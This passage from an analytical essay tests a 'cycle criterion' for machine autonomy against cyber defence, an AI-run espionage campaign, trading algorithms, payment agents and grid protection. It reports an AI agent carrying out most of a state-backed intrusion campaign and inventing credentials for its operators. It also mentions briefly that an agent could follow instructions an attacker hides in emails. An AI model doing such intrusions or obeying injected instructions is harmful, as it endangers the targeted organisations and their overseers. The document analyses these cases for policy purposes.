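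The software is autonomous under the cycle criterion, and human-supervised if an analyst is watching. The analyst can't prevent a mistaken disconnection but can usually reverse it before it does much harm, so the intervention window is long. The window is much shorter if the disconnected computer controls a drug pump, which is a good reason to set different rules for different machines in the same building.

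Weapons policy allows for this kind of defence. The US directive, for example, exempts ships' guns from senior review. When the UN expert group adopted its report, Turkey said it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection", according to the United Nations transcript. Kott, Théron and colleagues go further in a design for a NATO research group (*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, 2018). They expect defensive agents on the battlefield to delete or quarantine software without asking a human, because the radio link may be lost, and they accept that this could sometimes harm their own side.

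The main danger is that the same program runs on many computers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. A bad rule for disconnecting computers from a network could spread in the same way, although the 2024 crash involved neither an attack nor a decision to disconnect anything. Testing before release would help more than having a person approve each disconnection.

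### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

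Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It isn't clear whether "campaign" means the attack on one target or the whole operation. If it means one target, people made 120 to 180 such decisions across thirty targets. Either way, the agent worked mostly alone. At its peak, it often made several requests per second. At two per second, it would make 7,200 requests in an hour, or 1,200 for each human decision if people made six in that hour.

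The company's own descriptions differ slightly. It wrote of a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Fortune (2025) reported that it called the attack predominantly AI-orchestrated. The cycle criterion needs a more exact answer, and that answer depends on the task:

- People chose the organisations, so the agent was not autonomous for that.
- Within an organisation, the agent identified the most valuable databases. This resembles the last stage of a two-stage munition.
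- At the critical decisions the agent reported to its operators and waited, so it was semi-autonomous there.
- Between those decisions it ran without approval and was autonomous.

The whole campaign, counted as a single task, was semi-autonomous. Paragraph 25 doesn't apply, because espionage is not an attack and the agent was not a weapon. If it did apply, the word "capable" in that paragraph would make the campaign autonomous, provided the agent could have continued without the approvals.

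The operators also relied on the agent for information, but it sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret. A person who decides on the next step from such a report has the authority to refuse it but may lack the facts needed to judge whether to do so.

Misuse has continued in 2026. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with more than 30 numbered threat groups, compared with one for the report on the 2025 campaign. The count doesn't show how many of these groups let an agent run an intrusion, and part of the increase may be due to better detection or to the later report covering a wider subject.

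### When the attacker gives the approval

The cycle criterion puts the Slammer worm, which could do only one thing, in the most autonomous class. An agent that can study an unfamiliar network and write its own software to break into it counts as semi-autonomous if it stops for a few approvals. Ranking dangers by these classes would therefore place the worm above the agent.

This classification is reasonable for the worm, since nobody could recall it, but it misplaces the agent because it gives full credit for a human step regardless of who takes it. A soldier who approves a strike answers to a commander and to the law of armed conflict, and may refuse because a school is next to the target. The operators of the 2025 campaign wanted the intrusions to succeed. When they checked the agent's work, they could catch its invented passwords and send it after something better, so their approvals made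 the campaign more effective without protecting anyone.

The human step did limit the scale of the operation. If an operator can make 30 careful decisions a day and each campaign needs five, the operator can handle six campaigns a day. Without those decisions, the limit would be the cost of computing. So the criterion identifies a real constraint even in this case, but a group can raise that limit by hiring more operators or by thinking less about each decision.

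Anthropic, the model's supplier, stopped the campaign after investigating for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It could cut off access to the model, but only after it noticed the activity. For criminal or hostile use, placing duties on the company that supplies the model therefore seems more useful than requiring approvals from the person who misuses it. Such duties could depend on a model's hacking ability, which some governments have begun to treat as grounds for control.

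### Counter-attack

A defender could also let its software strike back. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told the magazine *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would block incoming attacks automatically and could retaliate with no person involved. He worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States would then hit a Russian hospital.

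The argument for leaving out the human step is speed, as with the ship's gun. But the gun protects the ship by destroying the missile, whereas most urgent protection in a network comes from isolating computers and blocking traffic. A defender can disconnect an infected computer without knowing who infected it. Against Slammer, a counter-attack on one of the 75,000 infected computers would have achieved almost nothing, and it would have hit another victim. Speed matters more when a single server directs the attack and shutting it down would stop the whole attack. Even then, blocking the server's traffic often gives the defender time to find out whose server it is.

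Finding out who is behind a cyberattack can take weeks. In February 2018 a program disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code contained clues that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that someone had planted them, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers. Software that compared the code with a library of known attackers, much as a Harpy drone compares radar signals, might well have retaliated against North Korea. Such comparisons are less reliable on a network because the attacker can choose much of the evidence that the defender sees, while a radar can't hide that it is transmitting.

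Mistakes could also multiply. Suppose two countries have systems that each respond to an attack within half a second. If an officer needs ten minutes to read and understand the first alert, the systems could make 1,200 moves in the meantime.

Under international law, a state that takes countermeasures against a country it wrongly blames for an attack is responsible for breaking the law, whether an officer or a program made the mistake. Requiring an officer's approval would add little if the officer had ten seconds and a screen that showed a country's name with a confidence score of 95%. Approval is useful only if the officer can wait for the evidence, which gives up most of the speed that was the reason for automating.

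A workable rule would let software act alone inside the defender's own network and require a person's decision before it changes anything on someone else's computers. Inspectors could check this fairly easily because it depends on who owns the affected computer, not on how independent the software is, though rented servers would cause some disputes. The hardest exception is automatic wartime retaliation against a list of enemy servers that commanders have approved. They would have chosen the targets before activation, as with a missile, but an attacker can move to a new server in minutes, and the old address may then belong to someone else.

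## Trading algorithms and financial agents

Machines have completed the whole cycle in financial markets for decades. A high-frequency trading program receives new prices from an exchange, calculates whether a trade would be profitable and sends an order, often in well under a thousandth of a second. No person could approve the order in that time, and no regulator requires it. European law defines these programs in nearly the same words that weapons policy uses for autonomous weapons, so markets show what the cycle criterion leads to outside weapons.

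### The EU definition

MiFID II, the directive that has governed EU securities markets since 2018, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39). As the law firm Hogan Lovells (2016) quotes it, the definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm sets individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and what to do with it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades. Britain kept the definition when it left the EU, and it remains in the glossary of the Financial Conduct Authority (the FCA's *algorithmic trading*).

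Paragraph 25 of the UN text covers a weapon only if it can identify, select and engage a target, whereas the EU definition covers an algorithm that determines just one parameter of a trading order. Because the EU definition allows for "limited" human intervention, it also covers systems in which a person plays some part.

Some firms argued that their trading was not algorithmic if a trader had to authorise each order. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, rejects this argument in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, because the trader's approval doesn't change the fact that an algorithm determined the order's parameters. The table applies ESMA's reading to a trader who buys 10,000 shares.

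| What the software does | What the trader does | Algorithmic trading? | Class under the cycle criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the purchase | Types in the order and sends it | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Picks the exchange and nothing else | Decides everything else | No | Autonomous for picking the exchange |
| Sets the price and quantity | Clicks to approve | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
| Splits the order and times the pieces | Starts the program | Yes | Autonomous for timing and size |

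In the third case, a firm can't avoid the rules by having a person click to approve, as nominal approval can allow in weapons policy. But "limited or no human intervention" then excludes very little. ESMA itself calls professional trading without algorithms an exception. The same reading would make a tank gun autonomous if a computer set its elevation, even though the gunner chose the target and fired.

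The first case leaves a gap that also exists in weapons policy. A trader who copies an algorithm's every suggestion into the order form without thinking falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm handles the execution. Entering the orders by hand slows trading but doesn't improve the suggestions.

### Duties without a decision on each order

Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its regulator, which can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements, many of which resemble the duties on autonomous weapons.

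| Weapons-style duty | Closest duty on trading firms |
|---|---|
| Legal review | The firm checks before deployment that the algorithm obeys the regulation and the exchange's rules |
| Senior approval | A person whom senior management has designated authorises deployment and every substantial update |
| Testing | Tests away from the live market, and yearly stress tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months |
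| Limits on use | Preset limits on instruments, prices, order sizes, positions and number of exchanges |
| Means of switching off | A kill function that can immediately cancel all orders not yet executed |
| Human judgement on each use of force | No equivalent for each order |

Several limits work automatically. Price collars block orders outside a set range. After a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Real-time monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, though a fast program could have sent thousands of orders by then. The kill function cancels waiting orders but doesn't undo completed trades.

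People therefore make their decisions before trading starts, when they approve the algorithm and set its limits, or after something has gone wrong. EU law also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader insists. These firms must use hard blocks. A warning alone is a weak safeguard, as a Citigroup trader's error in London showed in May 2022. The trader meant to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but entered a basket worth 444 billion. Automatic controls blocked 255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings, most of which were visible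 only by scrolling, and the remaining 189 billion went to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth, and Nordic share prices plunged, before the trader cancelled the order.

The human step failed at the warning, but a person later cancelled the order. By then, the automatic block had removed more than half of the basket, and the algorithm was spreading the rest over the day, which left time to notice the mistake. The crash led ESMA to review firms' controls, and ESMA now recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again.

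### The US market access rule

American law imposes similar duties without defining autonomy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including brokers that give customers that access. The broker must have controls that stop orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

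Market access triggers the limits, which apply equally to orders typed by customers and orders from programs. Nobody has to decide how much a human contributed, which avoids the disputes about approval. This seems the better design when the harm from a bad order doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. It wouldn't work for a duty of human judgement, because that duty has to specify what the human does.

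### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the CFTC (the futures regulator) and the SEC, is the official account. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell about 4.1 billion dollars' worth of futures on the S&P 500, in the form of 75,000 E-Mini contracts. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

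Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume without adding many lasting buyers. Because the program sold a fixed share of the volume, this trading made it sell faster into a falling market. For example, if such trading raises the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume raises its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute.

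At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because it detected that further sales would push the price down too far. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. The selling program kept running and finished its order during the recovery.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to blaming this order, saying that it was a genuine hedge by a manager with a 75-billion-dollar portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. Those figures are compatible with the official account, since a seller with a small share of trading can still push prices down sharply if most of the other trading is the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders that day, but it is doubtful that these could have caused the crash.

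The program autonomously set the timing and size of each order, while people had chosen what to sell and how much in total. Having a person approve each order would probably have achieved little, because each was small and close to the market price. The missing human decision came earlier in the process. The company had once sold a similar amount by combining manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes for this one. A price limit in the program could have had much the same effect as human involvement.

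No supervisor ordered the five-second pause that helped. It was too short for most people to understand the crash, but long enough to interrupt programs that were reacting to each other. An inspector who examined each program separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those before the plunge. For a share worth 40 dollars before the plunge, a sale at 15 dollars was cancelled but a sale at 17 dollars stood. A notice on new cancellation rules, the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), concedes that the choice of 60% was not clear or transparent to traders and added to the confusion.

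### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but one technician missed a server. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. A change in 2005 had disabled the stop, and nobody had tested the function again. The new code reused the setting that turned on the old function.

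The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that on 1 August 2012 the faulty server received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders for them as though nothing had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost more than $460 million.

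People had plenty of chances to intervene. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the disabled function, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees saw the positions growing as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, which viewers had to know by heart. The technicians then tried to repair the software while it was trading, but they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

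Humans supervised Knight's system, and they had 45 minutes to intervene, which is long compared with the time available to someone supervising a ship's gun. But they hadn't diagnosed the problem, and they had no rule requiring them to disconnect the system without a diagnosis. At a constant rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have reduced the firm's loss from 460 million dollars to about 51 million. A supervisor can therefore make a large difference, but only with clear instructions to stop the system before investigating.

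The account where Knight's positions accumulated had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of nearly 2.5 million dollars a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading in about the first second. The market access rule already required such controls, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

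Measures introduced after the 2010 crash kept the damage from spreading. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, crediting the new halts for individual stocks and clearer rules on cancelling trades. The rules on cancelling trades didn't rescue Knight, however. According to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Most of those who traded with Knight therefore kept their gains.

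### Agents that choose their own strategy

A conventional trading algorithm follows a strategy that its designers wrote or trained and then tested. A language-model agent can read the news, decide that a strategy no longer works and try another. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with nobody approving the trades, and four lost money.

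A financial agent sets the price, timing and quantity of orders, so it easily fits the wording of MiFID II. But a second text specifies when human intervention counts as limited or absent. In the British version, Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, this is the case when an automated system makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". A firm could argue that an agent that invents its own strategy has no such parameters and is exempt. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would free the most independent systems from rules that bind the simplest ones. The user's goal and spending limit are also parameters set in advance.

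The duties fit AI agents less well than the definition does. ESMA expects each strategy to have a defined objective, be distinguishable from others, and be tested before use and after any material change. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should make a firm consider new tests. But an agent can change its strategy between two trades without retraining, and no employee would have approved or recorded the change. ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change covers part of this problem, but ESMA offers no special test for language models.

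A firm could instead test the agent as a whole in many simulated markets and rely on hard limits for what the tests miss. Limits on price and size work regardless of how the agent reasons, but they don't stop it from trading illegally in small amounts, for example by placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts may come only on the next trading day.

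Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI-based trading. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. It holds a firm fully responsible for any algorithm it buys from others, and wants the firm to be able to explain how AI affects its trading decisions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said that it does not plan separate rules for AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more worried, warning in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had pointed out in 2024 that firms using the same few models may all trade the same way.

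These warnings concern how systems behave collectively or what goals a system acquires. A person who approved each order would have difficulty noticing either. Market-wide halts and limits on a firm's total exposure address these risks more directly, although neither would reveal what a model had learned.

### Agents that pay

Unlike trading law, payment law often requires a person to confirm each transaction. For most online payments, EU banks must check that the customer is making the payment, usually through a phone and a code or fingerprint, and must tie that check to the exact amount and payee. Exemptions include some small payments and later instalments of a subscription. A ten-second check is a minor delay for a household that makes a few payments a day, but it would make high-frequency trading impossible.

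This rule becomes a problem for a shopping agent at checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, offers two solutions. The user can sign a particular basket of goods, or sign an instruction in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, after which the agent buys without asking again. The signed basket is like a missile fired at one tank, and the advance instruction is like a Harpy's target profile.

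Suppose a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most 200 euros as soon as they go on sale, and the agent buys forged ones from a fraudulent site. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an *unauthorised* payment by the end of the next business day. But this payment met every condition the user had signed, so the bank could call it authorised and leave the user to pursue the seller. The user's approval matters here mainly because it affects who bears the loss, which the spending limit at least caps at 200 euros.

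### What money allows

Trading systems can complete the cycle millions of times a day without a person judging each action, and a legislator can accept this while still requiring tests, limits and a way to stop. The absence of a human step is therefore, on its own, a weak reason to require one. At Knight, people could not have paid more attention to each order, and a working limit would have been enough.

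The example carries over to weapons only partly. Exchanges can cancel some trades, courts can order compensation, and a firm can hold capital to cover its own mistakes. When a regulator accepts a position limit of 2 million dollars, it accepts that the firm may lose part of that sum through an error, because the firm can pay. A limit on a weapon's ammunition or search area also caps the number of errors, but no reserve can replace the people those errors kill.

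Some financial losses can't be recovered. Knight Capital's mistake moved prices for other investors, who were never fully compensated, and a cryptocurrency payment to a thief is usually gone for good. If a crash ruined several large banks at once, many people could lose their jobs and savings before any court heard a claim. Regulators impose light duties on each automated order partly because they have built limits, halts and capital requirements around automated trading. The case for light duties is weaker for an agent that moves money outside those safeguards.

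## Power grids and other infrastructure

Engineers often design infrastructure to act without human approval because a person would be too slow. A short circuit or an overheating reactor can wreck equipment before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. Machines have therefore disconnected power lines, customers and whole plants by themselves for decades, in some cases under rules that leave no time for a person to approve the action.

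### Protective relays

A protective relay monitors a piece of electrical equipment and disconnects it when something goes wrong. IEEE's *Relay Protection*, an introduction from the engineers' professional association, describes several types. The distance relay, which protects power lines, works as follows:

1. Sensors at one end of the line measure the voltage and the current.
2. The relay calculates the impedance, which is roughly the voltage divided by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is.
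3. The relay compares the result with a setting that usually corresponds to 80 to 85% of the line's length.
4. If the impedance is below the setting, the relay immediately sends a signal to a circuit breaker, which opens and cuts the current.

Suppose a line is 100 kilometres long and has an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, so engineers set the relay to 24 ohms, which is 80% of the line's impedance. In normal operation the relay measures 231,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, which gives 231 ohms, so it leaves the breaker closed. If a tree falls on the line 50 kilometres away, the relay measures 60,000 volts and 4,000 amperes, which gives 15 ohms, so it opens the breaker. For a fault near the far end, it would wait briefly because the fault might be on the next line, where another relay should act first.

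When lightning struck a British transmission line on 9 August 2019, protective relays cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, according to ESO, then the operator of Britain's electricity system. Nobody can intervene that quickly, so such a relay is fully autonomous in the sense used for weapons. An engineer made the human decision long before by choosing the relay's setting, much as the crew of a Harpy loitering munition chooses a target profile.

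### Load shedding

The lightning strike also led to automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid. At every moment, power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use. If a large station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid may go dark.

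Just after the lightning strike, an offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts and a gas-fired power station also lost output. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays disconnected more than a million customers, about 973 megawatts of demand, according to *GB Power System* (2019), an official British report. But about 600 megawatts of small generators went offline at the same moment, so the net relief was only around 350 megawatts. The frequency returned to normal within five minutes of the strike. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver and colleagues, 2021) adds that the event disrupted rush-hour trains and affected an airport and a hospital.

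The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) makes the thresholds law in Europe. In continental Europe, load shedding must start at 49 hertz with 5% of demand and reach 45% at 48 hertz, in at least six steps. Grid operators must also avoid any "intentional time delay" beyond the time that relays and breakers need. Waiting for a person's approval would be such a delay, so the law in effect requires the machine to act alone.

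NERC, the body that oversees North American grid reliability, has a standard for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada called *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. It requires larger distributors to shed about 7% of their load at each of four thresholds: 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 hertz. Each stage must finish within 0.30 seconds, including the time the breaker takes to open. If the frequency fell by 0.2 hertz per second, the rate the standard uses to test relays, all four stages would be complete 3.3 seconds after it passed 59.5 hertz. If an operator took 10 seconds to approve the first stage, the frequency would already have fallen to 57.5 hertz, below the 57.8 hertz at which the standard lets some older nuclear plants disconnect.

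### Shutting down a chemical plant

Chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. Sensors measure pressure, temperature or level, and a controller closes valves or stops pumps if a reading exceeds a limit. Designers often use three sensors and act when two agree, so that one broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

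The time available to respond depends on the process. Suppose a reactor vessel can withstand 25 bar, the system acts at 20 bar, and a runaway reaction raises the pressure by 0.5 bar per second. The pressure would reach the vessel's limit 10 seconds after the system acts. If the sensors and controller take 1 second and the valve takes 4, the feed stops at 22.5 bar. An operator who needed 30 seconds to work out what was happening would be 20 seconds too late.

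The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. A level 2 function must work at least 99 times in 100, and a level 3 function at least 999 times in 1,000. Neither the US directive nor paragraph 25 sets such a number for weapons.

### Why nobody treats a relay as a weapon

Relays, load shedding and safety shutdowns all sense, decide and act without a human step. Load shedding can cut power to a million people, more than most weapons could affect. Yet nobody proposes that senior officials approve each relay, or that a human judge each time whether one should open a breaker. People might give four reasons for this. Comparing a relay with a landmine, which also meets the cycle criterion, helps to test them.

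| Reason | True of a relay? | True of a landmine? | Can the cycle criterion express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | No, since following any rule counts as deciding |
| Tested behaviour | Yes | Usually | No |
| Defined safe state | Mostly | No | No |
| Narrow scope | Yes, one line or group of customers | Yes, one spot | Partly, since it names the task but not its size |

Fixed rules are useful mainly because they make good tests possible. Engineers can feed a relay an artificial fault and check that it responds in time. But a fixed, well-tested rule can still be terrible, as a mine's is. Testing is also one of the duties in weapons-style oversight, so it would be circular to exempt a device because someone has tested it. Relays are not really exempt anyway. Under the NERC standard, for instance, utilities must document every year how much load each stage would shed.

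A relay acts to make equipment safe, unlike a mine or other weapon, which is safe until it acts. Once a relay cuts the current to a line, the line can't start a fire, and operators can switch it on again. Cutting the current can still do harm, because the line may supply a hospital, and a chemical plant can be dangerous to restart. But these harms are usually smaller and easier to reverse than those of an explosion.

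The cycle criterion therefore omits the most important reason here. A general rule for autonomous software could not rely on the word "weapon" to exclude such machines, so it would need to mention the safe state explicitly and specify whose safety counts.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours.

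Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of it, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it. When the voltage got too high, relays disconnected generators to protect equipment. Those generators then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the rest.

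- From 12:32:00 the voltage rose, while large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts.
- At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it.
- At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 megawatts in several provinces.
- At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
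- At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

The loss of synchronism came only 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

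The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections in this failure broke the applicable requirements, and that some generators disconnected instantly because of a voltage measured somewhere other than at their connection to the grid. But even a compliant plant could disconnect at the upper limit of permitted operation, or 5 kilovolts above it. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

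People also contributed. Half an hour earlier, Spanish and French operators had noticed power swinging back and forth across the grid and calmed it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but switching them on by hand was too slow. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The expert panel recommends automatic switching, which would remove the human step from this part of Spain's voltage control and make it autonomous.

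### What counts as the system

The cycle criterion gives different results at three scales of the Iberian grid. Each relay is a fully autonomous system, but none could black out two countries by itself. A solar plant, with its relays and controls, is also autonomous in disconnecting itself. The whole grid is harder to classify. People were controlling it all morning, so over several hours it was semi-autonomous for some tasks and supervised for others. In the last 22 seconds it was in practice fully autonomous, although the operators were still present and nobody had changed a setting.

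Tracing which program directs another works for a chain of software agents, but it fails here because no relay instructed the others. They all reacted to the same voltage, as trading programs react to the same price. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and components "operating together", and relays on one grid arguably do that. But the phrase would then also cover every rooftop solar panel in Spain. Many of those panels also disconnected, and the grid operators couldn't see them.

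It seems better to give duties to both the plant owner and the grid operator, without deciding whether the plant or the grid is "the" system. The owner can check a plant's relays, but only the grid operator can check what happens when a hundred of them respond to the same disturbance, so the operator should have to simulate that and keep enough reserve. The panel divides its recommendations in much this way, and its simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The recommendations are voluntary, however, and Power Magazine notes that the panel's mandate doesn't include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

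### AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, from a valve to a power grid. The main international advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with its Australian counterpart and other security agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

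The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure "without a human in the loop". They add that language models can invent plausible but false information and so "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can handle these through their usual change-approval procedure. If it changes the control logic itself, the agencies want a person to have to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. Operators should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

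The agencies advise keeping a human in the loop partly because AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. A person would be slower still, so the advice makes sense only if it keeps AI out of fast functions, such as relays, and limits it to slower ones, where a person has time to approve its actions.

The agencies don't ask for a person to supervise every automatic device. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include some conventional safety shutdown systems, but they concentrate on machine learning, language models and agents. Learned models can become less accurate when a plant changes its processes, and engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. CISA also warns that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failures, a serious concern after the Iberian blackout. The distinction therefore depends on how well engineers can predict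 what a device will do, which is not part of the cycle criterion.

The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act, which has a category for AI in critical infrastructure. The guidance also doesn't define "limit", so a company that lets AI control one pump and another that lets it control fifty could both claim to comply. Human approval may also become a less effective check over time. The agencies themselves warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, and an approver needs those skills to refuse approval.

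Some companies have already removed the human step. In 2016 Google used a learning system from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend cooling settings for data centres, which staff then applied. By 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling itself, within safety limits and with operators able to take back control. Under the cycle criterion, it went from semi-autonomous to human-supervised. Cooling errors are fairly easy to recover from because a building warms up slowly and a conventional controller can take over.

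### A relay, an adviser and an agent

Suppose a company running a regional grid has a relay on one of its lines and is choosing between two ways of using a learning system. As an adviser, the system suggests every 15 minutes how much each power station should produce, and operators have accepted its last 1,000 suggestions. As an agent, it makes the same calculation but sends the new schedules to the power stations itself, while an operator watches and can cancel them.

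| | Relay | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class under the cycle criterion | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Human-supervised |
| Direct effect of one error | One line disconnected | Wrong schedule for the region | Wrong schedule for the region |
| Can engineers test nearly every response? | Yes | No | No |
| Defined safe state | Line off | None, since stations must keep producing | None, for the same reason |

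The criterion puts the agent in the same category as the relay and the adviser in a different one. Yet the agent and the adviser would give the region the same schedules as long as operators accept everything the adviser recommends, and the relay needs the least new oversight of the three. The operators may be approving the schedules only nominally, although 1,000 acceptances could also mean that the adviser is very good.

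Requiring an operator to approve each order is not clearly safer than letting the learning system act while an operator watches. Suppose the system wrongly orders a gas-fired station to cut its output by 300 megawatts, and the station does so at 10 megawatts per minute. If an operator watching the system cancels the order after 5 minutes, output has fallen by 50 megawatts. An operator who approved the same order on the system's advice may consider the matter settled and notice the error only after 20 minutes, when output has fallen by 200 megawatts.

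But the human step matters when nobody is paying attention. If the operator leaves the desk, the adviser's suggestions stay on the screen, while the agent keeps issuing orders. An agent can also issue new orders every few seconds, and a language-model agent that reads maintenance reports or emails might follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them. The relays would still protect the equipment from a bad schedule, but by disconnecting it, as they did in Spain.

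The equipment an agent controls matters as much as the agent itself. A large battery can change its output by 300 megawatts in about a second, so an operator who could easily correct the order to the gas-fired power station could not correct one to the battery in time. Quick changes in output can also disturb the grid themselves. ENTSO-E found that some Spanish plants changed their output so fast that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on or off. A sensible permission setting would therefore require a person to approve large changes at slow power stations, where there is time to think, and put a fixed limit on how far and how fast the agent may change a battery's output.

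## Other criteria, tested on the same cases

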